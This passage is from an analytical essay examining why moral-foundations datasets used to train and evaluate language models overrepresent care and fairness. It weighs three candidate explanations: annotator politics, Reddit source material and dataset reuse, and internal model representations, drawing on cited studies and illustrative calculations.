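Comparing total counts for the individualizing and binding foundations makes sense only if the foundations in each group share something that the other group's foundations lack.

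In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the two groups of foundations inside 14 language models. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version further trained to follow instructions. They gave each model about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation and recorded the numbers inside the model at the end of each one. They compared the average for each foundation with the average for the others to find a direction in the model's internal space that stands for that foundation. They then fed in Reddit comments that people had labelled with a single foundation and measured the distance between the comments for each pair of foundations.

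Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, all except the two versions of one Qwen model. Loyalty and authority were very close together in all 14, while sanctity was far from the others in 12. In one Llama model, the distance between loyalty and authority was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority (in units of the typical spread within a group of comments). Roughly, care and sanctity were each separate, with fairness, loyalty and authority grouped between them.

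Yu and colleagues warn against treating this as a test of the theory in humans. They suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority are close together because both stages of training reward compliant behaviour. This closeness can't come only from instruction training, since fairness is also closer to authority than to care in six of the seven base models. The choice of comments may also play a part, since many are about politics, where complaints about injustice are often about governments or the police.

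The directions are also fairly weak. The base models separated authority from mere breaches of convention better than they did any other foundation, but its median score was only 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Loyalty's median was 0.56. Small distances between foundations are less surprising when the method has trouble detecting the foundations at all.

Mformer makes a similar mistake, however. On the Moral Foundations Vignettes it scored 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty, and it tended to mistake some loyalty cases for authority. One was a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team, which is almost exactly the example of loyalty that annotators saw for Social-Chem-101. This confusion doesn't change the total for the binding foundations, which include both loyalty and authority. But if classifiers built on language models tend to confuse fairness with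 authority, which belong to different groups, their totals for the two groups could be well off even when they are right about care and sanctity.

The contrast between American and Iranian survey answers suggests that the two groups aren't stable across human cultures either. Yu and colleagues, summarizing research by Atari and colleagues, write that no single arrangement fits every society and that in some non-Western samples, fairness doesn't consistently go with care.

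A dataset with a lot of fairness content and little care content would count as strongly individualizing, but readers from a society that links fairness to order and rank might disagree. This problem weakens claims about the two totals more than it weakens claims about single foundations. Separate figures for the five foundations avoid it. Psychologists also dispute whether the five foundations are distinct concerns or only different forms of perceived harm.

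### The Value Imprint audit

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an audit of three datasets that developers use to train assistants after the initial training on text, found that justice and rights were among the rarest values. This seems to contradict the complaint about moral datasets. The largest of the three, from Anthropic, contains pairs of conversations with an assistant and a record of which one a person preferred.

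Obi and colleagues took their categories from philosophy, not from moral foundations theory. They searched nine journals for the phrase "human value", kept 120 articles, and grouped the values discussed there into seven categories. Five researchers then hand-labelled 6,501 items from the Anthropic dataset, giving each item one label for its dominant value. They had discussed the categories at length beforehand, and on a trial set of 200 items their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

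| Category | Items | Share of all items | Share without the two information categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 37.0% | – |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% | – |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% | 29.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% | 18.4% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% | 9.7% |

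The audit and the complaint are compatible, mainly because they are about different kinds of data. Two thirds of the audited items are requests for facts or practical help, such as where to get a flu vaccination, so every moral concern will look rare in the audit. Moral datasets leave out such requests by design.

Even among the remaining items, where justice and rights make up about 10%, the audit can't show whether the binding foundations are neglected. None of its seven categories corresponds to loyalty, authority or sanctity, and the closest values are spread across several categories, with obeying the law under duty, order under well-being, and modesty under civility. An item about respecting one's elders could fit in more than one. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are mostly Western and that the same data might look different under other categories.

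The justice category doesn't match fairness very well, either. One of its examples is a user asking why it's wrong to hit a dog, which would count as care in moral foundations theory. If Obi and colleagues had moved such items to empathy, justice would have been even rarer, and the data would fit the usual complaint that harm dominates more closely, except that fairness would be among the neglected concerns.

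Because each item gets only one label, the counts also miss secondary values. A question about how to appeal an unfair parking fine would probably count as information seeking, although fairness is the reason for asking. The 3.1% is therefore the share of items where justice is the main point, and the share where it comes up at all must be higher.

The labels also don't show which values the training rewards. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their hand labels and ran it separately on the conversations people preferred and the ones they rejected. The results were nearly identical, with justice at 1.76% in both. The classifier seems to have responded more to a conversation's topic than to how the assistant handled it. For example, training on one item labelled as civility would hardly teach civility, because the user asks how to make society less beneficial to women and the preferred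 reply jokes about renaming them.

The classifier's 1.76% is also well below the 3.1% from the hand-labelled sample, which the researchers drew at random from the same dataset. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance in a sample of 6,501. Yet justice was the classifier's best category, with an F1 score of 88 out of 100. A good test score evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate count of a rare category, which is a reason to check any automatic count of sanctity against hand labels.

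The other two datasets have only the classifier's count. It found justice in 0.17% of one and 0.04% of the other, which is about 8 of the latter's 19,578 items. In The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025), Obi says the companies may no longer be using these versions of their datasets.

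## The view that annotators cause the imbalance

Moral datasets may contain so many rules about care and fairness because of who wrote and labelled them. American liberals give care and fairness more weight than loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the annotators, who are nearly all American, seem to lean liberal. They would tend to write rules about cruelty and unfairness, and to label rules that could fit several foundations as care or fairness. If so, dataset makers could fix much of the problem by recruiting different annotators.

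There is good evidence that liberals and conservatives describe their own morality differently, and some evidence that annotators lean liberal. But nobody seems to have checked whether liberal and conservative annotators apply the foundations at different rates. Even if they do, a politically balanced group of American annotators would probably change the counts only modestly.

### How liberals and conservatives differ

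The classic evidence comes from *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, in which Graham, Haidt and Nosek report four studies. In the first, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral judgements. In the second, 2,212 people in the United States gave similar ratings and also responded to more concrete statements, such as one that they would obey a commanding officer they disagreed with. In the third, 8,193 volunteers said how much money, if any amount, would get them to secretly do things such as kick a dog in the head, renounce their citizenship or get a blood transfusion from a child molester.

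The table shows how strongly politics predicted the answers in the second and third studies. A figure of 0.40 means that people who are one standard deviation more conservative score 0.40 standard deviations higher on that foundation, after adjusting for traits such as age, gender and education. Negative figures mean that liberals score higher.

| Measure | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
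|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ratings | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Agreement with statements | −0.32 | −0.43 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Money needed to break a taboo | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The first study shows the same pattern as the relevance ratings, with effect sizes between 0.16 and 0.34. Conservatives scored higher on all three binding foundations every time, but the liberal lead on care and fairness disappeared once money was involved. Graham, Haidt and Nosek suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to put a price on any moral rule. The 0.67 for loyalty is less certain than it looks, because answers to the four loyalty statements were barely consistent with one another (their reliability was 0.24, where 1 is perfect).

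The fourth study is the closest to annotation because it is about what people write. Graham, Haidt and Nosek counted foundation words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are very liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist ones, which are very conservative. The Baptists used authority words about twice as often (0.98% of all words against 0.46%) and sanctity words about two and a half times as often (0.64% against 0.25%). The Unitarians used more care, fairness and loyalty words. The researchers hadn't expected the loyalty result, but raters who read the passages found that the Unitarians were often arguing against group loyalty.

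When the raters scored whether each passage supported its foundation, all five differences between the two churches were in the expected direction, ranging from 0.41 standard deviations for loyalty to 1.82 for care. These are large differences, but the researchers chose the two denominations because they were far apart, and preachers choose their own topics. Ordinary annotators who all work from the same kinds of situation presumably differ less.

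More recent work suggests that surveys exaggerate the political gap. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, argue that the Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people for theories about their own morality, which their politics may strongly influence. They showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of concrete acts, adapted from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and asked which was worse.

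People on the left and right largely agreed about how bad the 74 acts were. The correlation (1 would be a perfect match) between their judgments was 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. When another 2,321 Americans compared statements from the questionnaire in the same way, the correlation was only 0.37. The two sides still had some differences over concrete acts involving care, authority and loyalty, but Blumenau and Lauderdale found no difference for sanctity. Both conservatives and liberals thought the care violations were worse on average than the loyalty or authority ones.

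This doesn't settle the question for sanctity. Blumenau and Lauderdale acknowledge that the researchers who created the vignettes found a strong link between politics and sanctity in their own survey of 416 Americans aged 18 to 40. Blumenau and Lauderdale attribute the difference in results mainly to survey design and to their larger, nationally representative samples.

Annotators also respond to concrete situations, so the vignettes are probably a better guide to their behaviour than the questionnaire. But someone who writes a rule has to decide what matters about a situation, and neither method measures that. A liberal and a conservative could agree exactly on how bad it is to insult one's father, but when they read about a family argument over money, only the conservative might think of respect.

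### Who the annotators were

The best data on annotators' politics come from the Moral Integrity Corpus. Ziems and colleagues asked their 186 workers about their political leaning and describe the group as primarily liberal. The 25% who leaned conservative produced 22% of the annotations.

The workers also completed a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Ziems and colleagues chart the average scores and report that liberal-leaning workers emphasized care and fairness over the other three foundations, while conservative-leaning workers valued all five more evenly. These annotators therefore show the usual political difference, at least in how they describe themselves.

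Politics may not be the annotator trait that matters most for sanctity. Ziems and colleagues cite earlier research showing that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform they used, tend to be less religious and more educated than the general population. A conservative who works there may care about taxes and policing without being devout.

Much less is known about the politics of the workers behind Social-Chem-101. Forbes and colleagues report how the workers' home states vote but not the workers' own political views, so a Republican in California would count as coming from a Democratic state. They also report that, of the 137 workers, 89% were white and 7% Black, 55% were women, 44% had a bachelor's degree, 63% had no children and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States.

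Age and gender can't fill this gap. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge the "cancelling" of public figures, found no significant relationship between annotators' questionnaire scores and their gender, age or role in the debate. The researchers therefore grouped annotators by their questionnaire answers instead. Similarly, we can infer little about how much the Social-Chem-101 workers cared about authority from the fact that 55% of them were women.

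Political leaning seems to be related to annotators' values. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study of how annotators' beliefs affect the labelling of toxic language, liberal annotators scored higher on empathy and altruism, while conservative annotators scored higher on traditionalism. The altruism questions were about social justice and equality, which are close to fairness.

Two other collections with foundation labels also had liberal-leaning annotators. Trager and colleagues report that the annotators of their Reddit corpus were more liberal than the average American and came from wealthier families. The five annotators of *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), a set of 3,000 labelled tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, leaned liberal and were relatively rich and well educated. The lean is fairly consistent across the datasets that report annotators'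 politics.

### How much a balanced group would change

Suppose the makers of the Moral Integrity Corpus had recruited enough conservatives for them to write half the rules instead of 22%. How much would the share of rules about sanctity rise? That depends on how often each group uses the label. If conservative-leaning annotators write a fraction *w* of the rules and use the label at rate *c*, and everyone else uses it at rate *o*, then

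share of items = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *o*.

Raising *w* from 0.22 to 0.50 changes the share by 0.28 × (*c* − *o*), or 0.28 times the gap between the groups.

To take invented rates, say that conservative-leaning annotators label 12% of their rules as sanctity and everyone else labels 8%. The share is then 0.22 × 12% + 0.78 × 8%, or 8.88%. With conservatives writing half the rules, it would be 10%. The gap is four percentage points, and 0.28 times four is the increase of 1.12 points. Larger gaps would have larger effects:

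| Rate among everyone else | Rate among conservative-leaning annotators | Share when conservatives write 22% | Share when they write 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| 8% | 16% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| 8% | 24% | 11.5% | 16.0% |

If only conservative-leaning annotators ever used the sanctity label, raising their share of the annotators from 22% to 50% would multiply the label's share by 50/22, or about 2.3. A label applied to 5% of rules would then rise to 11% at most. A more plausible gap might be the one between the Baptist and Unitarian sermons, where sanctity words were about two and a half times as common in the Baptist ones. With that gap, the same change in annotators would raise 5% to about 6.6%.

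Based on these calculations, political imbalance among American annotators is probably not the main reason sanctity is scarce. But a change of one or two points might reverse the order of foundations that are closer together, such as loyalty and fairness.

The calculation assumes that newly recruited conservatives would label items as the current ones do. If the current ones are unusually secular, recruiting from churches could have a bigger effect. The calculation also covers only shares of items. In shares of labels, a group that ticks more foundations per rule has more influence, because each group counts in proportion to the number of labels it gives.

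The Moral Integrity Corpus has data on its workers' political leaning and moral scores, which could be used to calculate directly how the foundation labels vary with the workers' politics. Ziems and colleagues point out that Social-Chem-101, ETHICS, Scruples and Moral Stories lack such data. But they don't break down the labels this way themselves, and nobody appears to have published such a breakdown since.

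The corpus is well suited to testing this view because three different people wrote a rule for each exchange with a chatbot. If politics did not influence who worked on which exchange, about half of the 38,000 exchanges would have at least one annotator who leans conservative and at least one who does not. Comparing their rules within each exchange would hold the topic constant, so a difference in sanctity labels would have to come from what the annotators wrote or how they labelled it.

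The main weakness would be the small number of workers. The conservative-leaning group has about 46 people, who wrote roughly 25,000 rules, or more than 500 each on average. A few people with unusual habits could shift the group's average, so the analysis would have to treat the worker, not the rule, as the unit.

### How training may narrow the differences

Annotators for these datasets were trained, so they weren't simply following their instincts. Workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus first had to pass a test on moral foundations. One of the researchers then checked every submission in a trial round, explained mistakes and admitted workers only after at least four correct submissions in a row. Forbes and colleagues also used a quiz, a trial period and regular feedback.

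This probably brought liberals' and conservatives' labels closer together, since both groups had learned the same conventions. It would have had less effect on what they chose to write about. A worker who wouldn't think of purity on their own can pass the test by recognizing it in someone else's rule, and then never write a rule about it. Political differences might therefore show up more clearly in the rules workers write than in how annotators label a fixed set of rules.

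### The test with 50 workers per rule

Forbes and colleagues tested whether annotators' backgrounds affected their answers, using the 400 rules from Social-Chem-101 that were each annotated by 50 workers. They looked at four answers: how many people would agree with the rule, how many would agree with its verdict on the action, how much cultural pressure the worker felt about the action, and how good or bad the action was according to the rule.

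The effects were small. Women, people in cities and people from more Democratic states tended to expect more agreement. The largest coefficient, for gender, was 0.104 on a question with five answer options. The coefficients for state politics were 0.052 and 0.075 on the two agreement questions and 0.023 on cultural pressure. State politics had no significant effect on the judgement of good or bad.

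This is weak evidence against the annotator explanation. Forbes and colleagues don't report whether workers' backgrounds affected their choice of foundation, which is the result that matters here. The questions they do report also left limited room for personal values. Two asked workers to estimate other people's opinions, and the one about good and bad asked them to record the judgement expressed in the rule rather than their own. Since everyone was labelling existing rules, the test couldn't detect differences in what people write.

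Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used the same 400 rules, which 100 people in total had annotated. They obtained the annotators' demographics from the dataset's creators and compared the annotators' estimates of agreement with those of 11 language models. The models' estimates were closest to those of annotators under 40, and often to those of annotators with higher incomes.

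The annotators' agreement on how many people would accept a rule was −0.032, just below the level expected by chance. So individuals differed a lot, although Forbes and colleagues had found that demographic traits predicted little of the difference. Galarnyk and colleagues didn't analyse the moral foundations either.

### Individual habits

The strongest evidence that foundation labels depend on the annotator comes from *Learning Moral Diversity* by Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026). They tried to predict each annotator's labels, instead of the majority's, in the hand-labelled Twitter corpus, which had 23 trained annotators. Their baseline was a language model that makes the same prediction for every annotator. They then added a layer with separate weights for each annotator, so the model could learn, for example, that one person often sees sanctity where another sees nothing.

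Including the annotator's identity improved the predictions for every foundation. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and averaged over three possible answers: the tweet expresses the foundation's virtue, its violation, or neither.

| Foundation | Same prediction for everyone | Adjusted for each annotator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 56.3 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
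| Loyalty | 62.1 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 74.9 | 5.2 |

Ren and colleagues relate this to the division between individualizing and binding foundations. Sanctity and authority stand out, but loyalty gained barely more than care, so the results don't match that division very closely.

A simpler version of the model learned only how readily each annotator gives each of the three answers, regardless of the tweet. It achieved about half of the gain for authority and nearly 40% of the gain for sanctity. Some people are therefore more inclined to see authority or sanctity than others, so a team's choice of annotators can affect how common these foundations appear.

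Ren and colleagues could not test whether politics explains those habits, because they had no access to the annotators' political views or questionnaire scores. Some of the patterns don't look political. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets leaned the same way on care but opposite ways on fairness, and two others rarely found either. Part of what the model learned may also reflect the tweets' topics, since some groups of annotators never labelled the same tweets.

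Individual habits matter most when there are few annotators. In *MFTCXplain*, each language had one annotator, except Portuguese, which had two. Authority accounts for about 15% of the words sorted into categories in the Persian part and about 1% in the Italian part. The difference could reflect the tweets or the cultures, or one annotator may have been much quicker to see authority than the other. With 186 workers, such habits should partly cancel out, unless most workers share them.

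### Annotators from a single country

The annotator explanation is more convincing as a claim about culture than about party politics. American liberals and conservatives may differ less from each other than both do from people elsewhere. The Moral Integrity Corpus accepted only workers in the United States, and Forbes and colleagues say that their rules reflect English-speaking cultures in North America. If all the annotators share a narrow idea of the moral domain, comparing liberal and conservative annotators won't reveal it.

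The same formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose, again with invented rates, that American annotators label 8% of their rules as sanctity, and annotators from a society with many rules about food, death and prayer label 40%. If each group wrote half the rules, the share would be 24%, three times the American figure. A gap that large between the groups would be enough to make sanctity a common foundation instead of a rare one.

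Sanctity was also the rarest foundation in DailyDilemmas, which GPT-4 wrote. This suggests that sanctity can be scarce even when no annotator writes the items, though it isn't a clean test because GPT-4 started from Social-Chem-101 and had learned from human text.

New annotators would also need suitable posts to respond to. A Brahmin could write many rules about purity during mourning, but probably not in response to a post about banning an ex from a Spotify account.

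## The view that source material and reused data cause the imbalance

Annotators can respond only to the situations they are given. If most of these are quarrels between partners, relatives and flatmates, a devout conservative and a secular liberal will both write mainly about hurt feelings and unfair treatment. On this view, the imbalance is in the source material before anyone writes a rule, and it spreads when later datasets reuse the same material.

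The evidence that source material causes the imbalance is good for authority, which can be several times as common on one Reddit forum as on another even when the same people label both. The evidence is less clear for sanctity, which is the rarest foundation in tweets, news, Reddit comments and Chinese posts, though none of these sources is religious.

### What people post on r/AmItheAsshole

The forum r/AmItheAsshole supplied the anecdotes in Scruples and, through them, more than a quarter of the situations in Social-Chem-101. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), some of whom later built Mformer, sorted the forum's threads by topic. A program grouped 102,998 threads into 70 clusters by their wording. Three researchers independently named each cluster after looking at its most common words and six sample posts. The team then merged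 clusters with the same name and set aside three that they couldn't agree on, leaving 47 topics that cover 93.5% of the threads.

Communication and relationships are the most common topics. Others include family, friends, roommates, money, work, school, celebrations, pets, food and driving. Most posts combine at least two topics, such as family and money.

Religion has its own topic, but it tends to come up in disputes between people, and it appears with children more often than chance would predict. In the Mformer paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe a dispute over how to treat wedding guests. A Catholic had invited atheist friends to the party but not to the ceremony, thinking they would be bored, and one friend was annoyed. Users who thought the Catholic was in the wrong mentioned sanctity more often than those who defended the decision, but they also argued that it would have been fairer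 to give everyone the choice.

Military life hardly appears. One researcher proposed the name "army" for a cluster, but the other two called it "entertain" and "relationships", and the cluster was one of three left without a topic. Rank does appear in topics such as work and school. One user asked whether it was wrong to fire an employee after his parents died, and the researchers read the winning verdict as an appeal to both authority and fairness. But bosses and teachers are a narrow sample of people with authority, who also include officers, judges and clergy.

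The forum's rules narrow the material further. Moderators don't allow posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy or conflicts with large social groups. This excludes posts about abortion, which many people see as a matter of sanctity, and some disputes that might involve loyalty to a nation or a religious community. The ban on violence also excludes cases of serious harm, so the rules don't simply favour care.

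Forbes and colleagues narrowed their sources further for Social-Chem-101. They took only the titles of Reddit posts, so annotators didn't see the stories behind them. From the corpus of short stories, they picked sentences that seemed to mention two people, which would exclude a sentence about a character breaking a fast alone.

Researchers still rely on r/AmItheAsshole, which now has 2.8 million visitors a week. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 135 dilemmas from it for the experiment in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They used 32 of the 47 topics and favoured those that users discuss often, so topics already rare on the forum were less likely to be included.

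### The same annotators on different forums

The best evidence that source material matters comes from the Reddit corpus of Trager and colleagues. The same pool of five annotators labelled comments from every forum, so their politics and habits can't explain much of the difference between forums. The table shows each foundation's share of labels on six forums, where a label counts if at least half the annotators gave it.

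| Forum | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/relationship_advice | 51% | 27% | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 47% | 34% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| r/confession | 49% | 29% | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| r/Conservative (US politics) | 27% | 40% | 5% | 22% | 6% |
| r/politics | 25% | 32% | 10% | 27% | 6% |
| r/neoliberal (French politics) | 11% | 39% | 14% | 33% | 3% |

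Annotators could mark two kinds of fairness, equality and proportionality, which the table combines, so an even split would give fairness 33% and the other foundations 17% each.

Authority's share ranges from 4% on r/relationship_advice to 33% in r/neoliberal's comments on the 2017 French election, so these annotators evidently could recognize authority when people wrote about governments. Sanctity never exceeds 9%, and it is no more common in political discussions than in personal quarrels. The annotators found about as much of it on r/Conservative as on r/politics, though they leaned liberal and may have overlooked some.

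Dataset makers have a practical reason to prefer personal forums. About a third of the comments from r/AmItheAsshole have no moral content by majority vote, compared with 57% of those from r/politics. A team that wants moral judgements will therefore find them faster on r/AmItheAsshole, where few comments concern authority.

The low figure for loyalty on r/AmItheAsshole may not carry over to Social-Chem-101. Trager and colleagues define loyalty as cooperation within a group and competition with outsiders, with patriotism and treason among their examples. Social-Chem-101's definition also covers family obligations, which come up constantly on the forum. The source material therefore explains a shortage of authority more convincingly than a shortage of loyalty.

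### Tweets, news and Reddit comments

The three corpora that Nguyen and colleagues used to train Mformer allow a broader comparison. The table converts their figures into shares of labels.

| Source | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Care and fairness together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 25% | 22% | 19% | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| News sentences | 21% | 20% | 21% | 21% | 17% | 41% |
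| Reddit comments | 28% | 31% | 12% | 20% | 10% | 58% |
| Even split | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The foundations look almost perfectly balanced in the news data, but this may be a result of how people labelled it. Each annotator received an article and a single foundation, and highlighted every passage that expressed that foundation. An annotator assigned to look for sanctity in a report about a budget will probably find something. If the foundations were spread evenly over the articles, this method would push each foundation's share towards 20%, regardless of the articles' content.

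Tweets and Reddit comments are easier to compare, because annotators could choose among all the foundations for each text. But the Reddit annotators had two fairness labels, which gave them an extra chance to choose fairness. In the version that Trager and colleagues published, care and fairness account for 69% of the Reddit labels if a label counts only when at least half the annotators chose it, instead of just one. Changing this rule shifts the share by about as much as the gap between tweets and Reddit comments.

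The tweets also reflect researchers' choice of topics. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) lists seven, with about 5,000 tweets each: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. A corpus of tweets about Ramadan and Veterans Day would presumably have very different proportions. The comparison with Reddit supports the idea that sources differ, but it doesn't show that Twitter is more balanced in general.

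### Chinese and other non-English corpora

Most labelled corpora are in English, but the foundations come in nearly the same order in a Chinese one, the Weibo corpus of Cao and colleagues. Of its 11,566 posts with moral content, about 30% are mainly about care, 22% fairness, 19% loyalty, 16% authority and 11% sanctity. The only difference in order from the tweets is that loyalty comes ahead of authority. Care and fairness together make up 53%, which is between the figures for tweets and Reddit comments. Annotators often gave a post several labels, but the corpus keeps only the main one, so the counts understate foundations that are usually secondary.

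The proportions vary widely between topics. Loyalty makes up 43% of the labels on posts about the volunteer army, many of which mock a film. Sanctity makes up 26% of the labels on posts about a meeting between the Chinese and American leaders, and care makes up 3%. On posts about protecting animals, sanctity is also 26%, but care is 50%. The same three annotators labelled all seven topics, so the source material seems to affect the proportions here, even for sanctity.

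However, some of these figures are odd. Loyalty accounts for only 5% of the labels for the Asian Games, where national teams compete. Cao and colleagues define sanctity broadly enough to include self-discipline and naturalness, so the 26% may have little to do with religion. They also note that Weibo's strict moderation discourages heated posts about politics, which may well reduce the number of posts about authority.

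Evidence from other languages is thinner for datasets that teach or test model ethics than for posts that people wrote for their own reasons. Clausen and colleagues describe several of these ethics datasets but don't count the moral foundations in them. One is CMoralEval, a Chinese test that draws on television programmes, newspapers and academic papers. Its idea of morality is based on Confucianism and the Communist Party's concept of civic morality. If sources matter, it should contain more loyalty and authority than a dataset built on Reddit, so counting its foundations would be a good test of that view.

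### Instructions and word lists

Researchers' instructions also affect what annotators write. The instruction in Social-Chem-101 to write as if for a five-year-old probably discouraged rules about adultery, treason or desecration, which few parents would explain to a small child. But it doesn't obviously favour care and fairness, because small children learn to obey their parents, say grace and avoid touching dirty things, as well as to share and not to hit.

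The instructions also asked for rules that make sense on their own and apply to other situations, which may have led workers to leave out rituals. In one example Forbes and colleagues gave workers, someone is angry with a sister who missed their father's funeral because of his criminal history. The sample rule is that relatives may cut off contact with a person who commits serious crimes, which applies widely but doesn't mention the funeral. Similarly, a worker might turn the Brahmin rule about not cutting one's hair after a father's death into "You should respect your family's traditions", which sounds more like authority than sanctity.

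Another instruction may have led workers to write more rules about the binding foundations. Workers who wrote several rules for one situation had to express a different idea in each. Someone who had already written that it's unkind to ignore a sick grandmother would need another idea, perhaps duty or respect. Nobody appears to have compared rules written under different instructions, so the overall effect of the instructions is unknown.

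Selecting material with a moral word list can preserve an imbalance or reduce it, depending on how researchers use the list. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues kept questions containing a word for any foundation. If 10,000 questions contain a care word and 1,000 contain a sanctity word, a filter like this keeps both groups, and questions with care words remain ten times as common as those with sanctity words.

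Trager and colleagues instead scored every comment separately for each foundation and drew half of their sample from comments in the top 5% for at least one of them. With 100,000 comments, for example, the top 5% would be 5,000 candidates for care and 5,000 for sanctity, however rare sanctity was. This method should have favoured sanctity, but people seldom discuss it on the forums sampled, and it received only 323 of the 6,308 foundation labels in the corpus, or 5%.

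### How later datasets reuse the same material

Clausen and colleagues found that 27 of the 45 datasets in their survey are linked by reuse. They trace most of these to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, which all depend mainly on Reddit and online workers. Some later teams copied items, while others showed them to workers or language models as examples. Even CMoralEval used rules of thumb from Social-Chem-101 as examples for generating new ones.

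The survey lists 18 of the 45 datasets as containing Reddit data. This probably understates Reddit's influence. The count leaves out Moral Stories, for example, which reuses rules from Social-Chem-101. Workers wrote many of those rules in response to Reddit posts.

One line of descent runs from ETHICS to a test in dozens of languages:

1. The line begins with ETHICS and its scenarios by British and North American online workers.
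2. In 2021, the makers of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, used material from ETHICS for questions about morality. These ask about moral standards in the United States as of 2020.
3. In 2024, OpenAI released MMMLU, a version of the exam that human translators had put into other languages. The moral questions still refer to American standards.
4. In 2025, the makers of Global-MMLU took ten of their 14 human-translated languages directly from MMMLU. They had criticized the cultural narrowness of such tests and had reviewers check some of the translations for cultural fit, but the moral questions kept their American scope.

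Translation changed the language of the questions but couldn't add cases about ritual or rank that the original workers hadn't thought of.

Reuse doesn't create an imbalance by itself, since a random tenth of Social-Chem-101 has about the same proportions as the whole. But it can make the evidence for an imbalance look stronger than it is. The Commonsense Norm Bank combines Scruples with two datasets that draw on it, Social-Chem-101 and Moral Stories, so one Reddit post could enter the Norm Bank several times in different forms. If an audit found little about sanctity in each of these four collections, the results would be closer to one finding than to four independent ones.

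### Separating source from annotator

Forbes and colleagues ran one test that varied the source and kept the labelling method the same. They used a language model trained on Social-Chem-101 to generate rules of thumb and foundation labels for 50,000 political headlines from 2018. They then checked whether the labels varied with the political leaning of the news source.

Headlines from left-leaning sources produced slightly more rules about fairness (a correlation of 0.050) and care (0.033). Those from right-leaning sources produced slightly more about loyalty (0.026) and sanctity (0.014), and there was no significant difference for authority. Forbes and colleagues say this strongly supports the research on liberals and conservatives by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. The directions mostly fit that research, but the effects are tiny. A correlation of 0.05 means that a source's leaning accounts for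 about 0.25% of the variation in the fairness label.

Replacing left-leaning headlines with right-leaning ones would therefore barely change the proportions. Source material could still matter, because left-wing and right-wing news sources cover many of the same events, so the test varied political slant much more than subject. The model had also learned to write rules from Social-Chem-101, so it may have turned every headline into the kind of rule found in that dataset.

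A better experiment would have two groups of people write rules for the same situations, and would use situations from two very different sources. A third group would label all the rules without knowing who wrote them, so that differences in labelling didn't get mixed up with differences in writing. Each group would need dozens of people, to keep one person's habits from swaying the result. The shares of rules about sanctity might look like this (the figures are invented):

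| Source of the situations | American online workers | Members of a devout community |
|---|---|---|
| r/AmItheAsshole | 5% | 9% |
| Questions sent to a religious adviser | 25% | 45% |

Changing the source raises the share by 20 points for the online workers and 36 for the devout group, an average of 28. Changing the annotators raises it by 4 points for the Reddit situations and 20 for the religious ones, an average of 12. In this example the source matters more, and it also affects how much difference the annotators make. Recruiting devout annotators would raise the share only slightly in a dataset built on r/AmItheAsshole, but much more in one that included questions about fasting, burial and prayer.

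Existing data cover only parts of this design. Trager and colleagues had the same annotators label different forums, but none of the forums was religious. The test with 50 workers per rule varied the annotators, but they didn't write new rules, and all the rules came from Social-Chem-101.

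## The view that harm and fairness rightly come first

Care and fairness may dominate moral datasets because of the annotators and source material, but an emphasis that arose by accident can still be right. Some psychologists and philosophers think that morality is mainly about harm and injustice, or that a system serving everyone should rely most on these concerns. Their arguments are good reasons to give care and fairness the most weight, but much weaker reasons to leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity. Dataset builders who explain their choices mostly give other reasons.

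### How children separate morality from convention

Much of the support for Turiel's account of the moral domain as justice, rights and welfare comes from interviews with children. A researcher describes someone misbehaving, such as a boy who hits a classmate or a girl who calls her teacher by her first name. The researcher asks the child whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whether it would be wrong at a school with different rules, and why.

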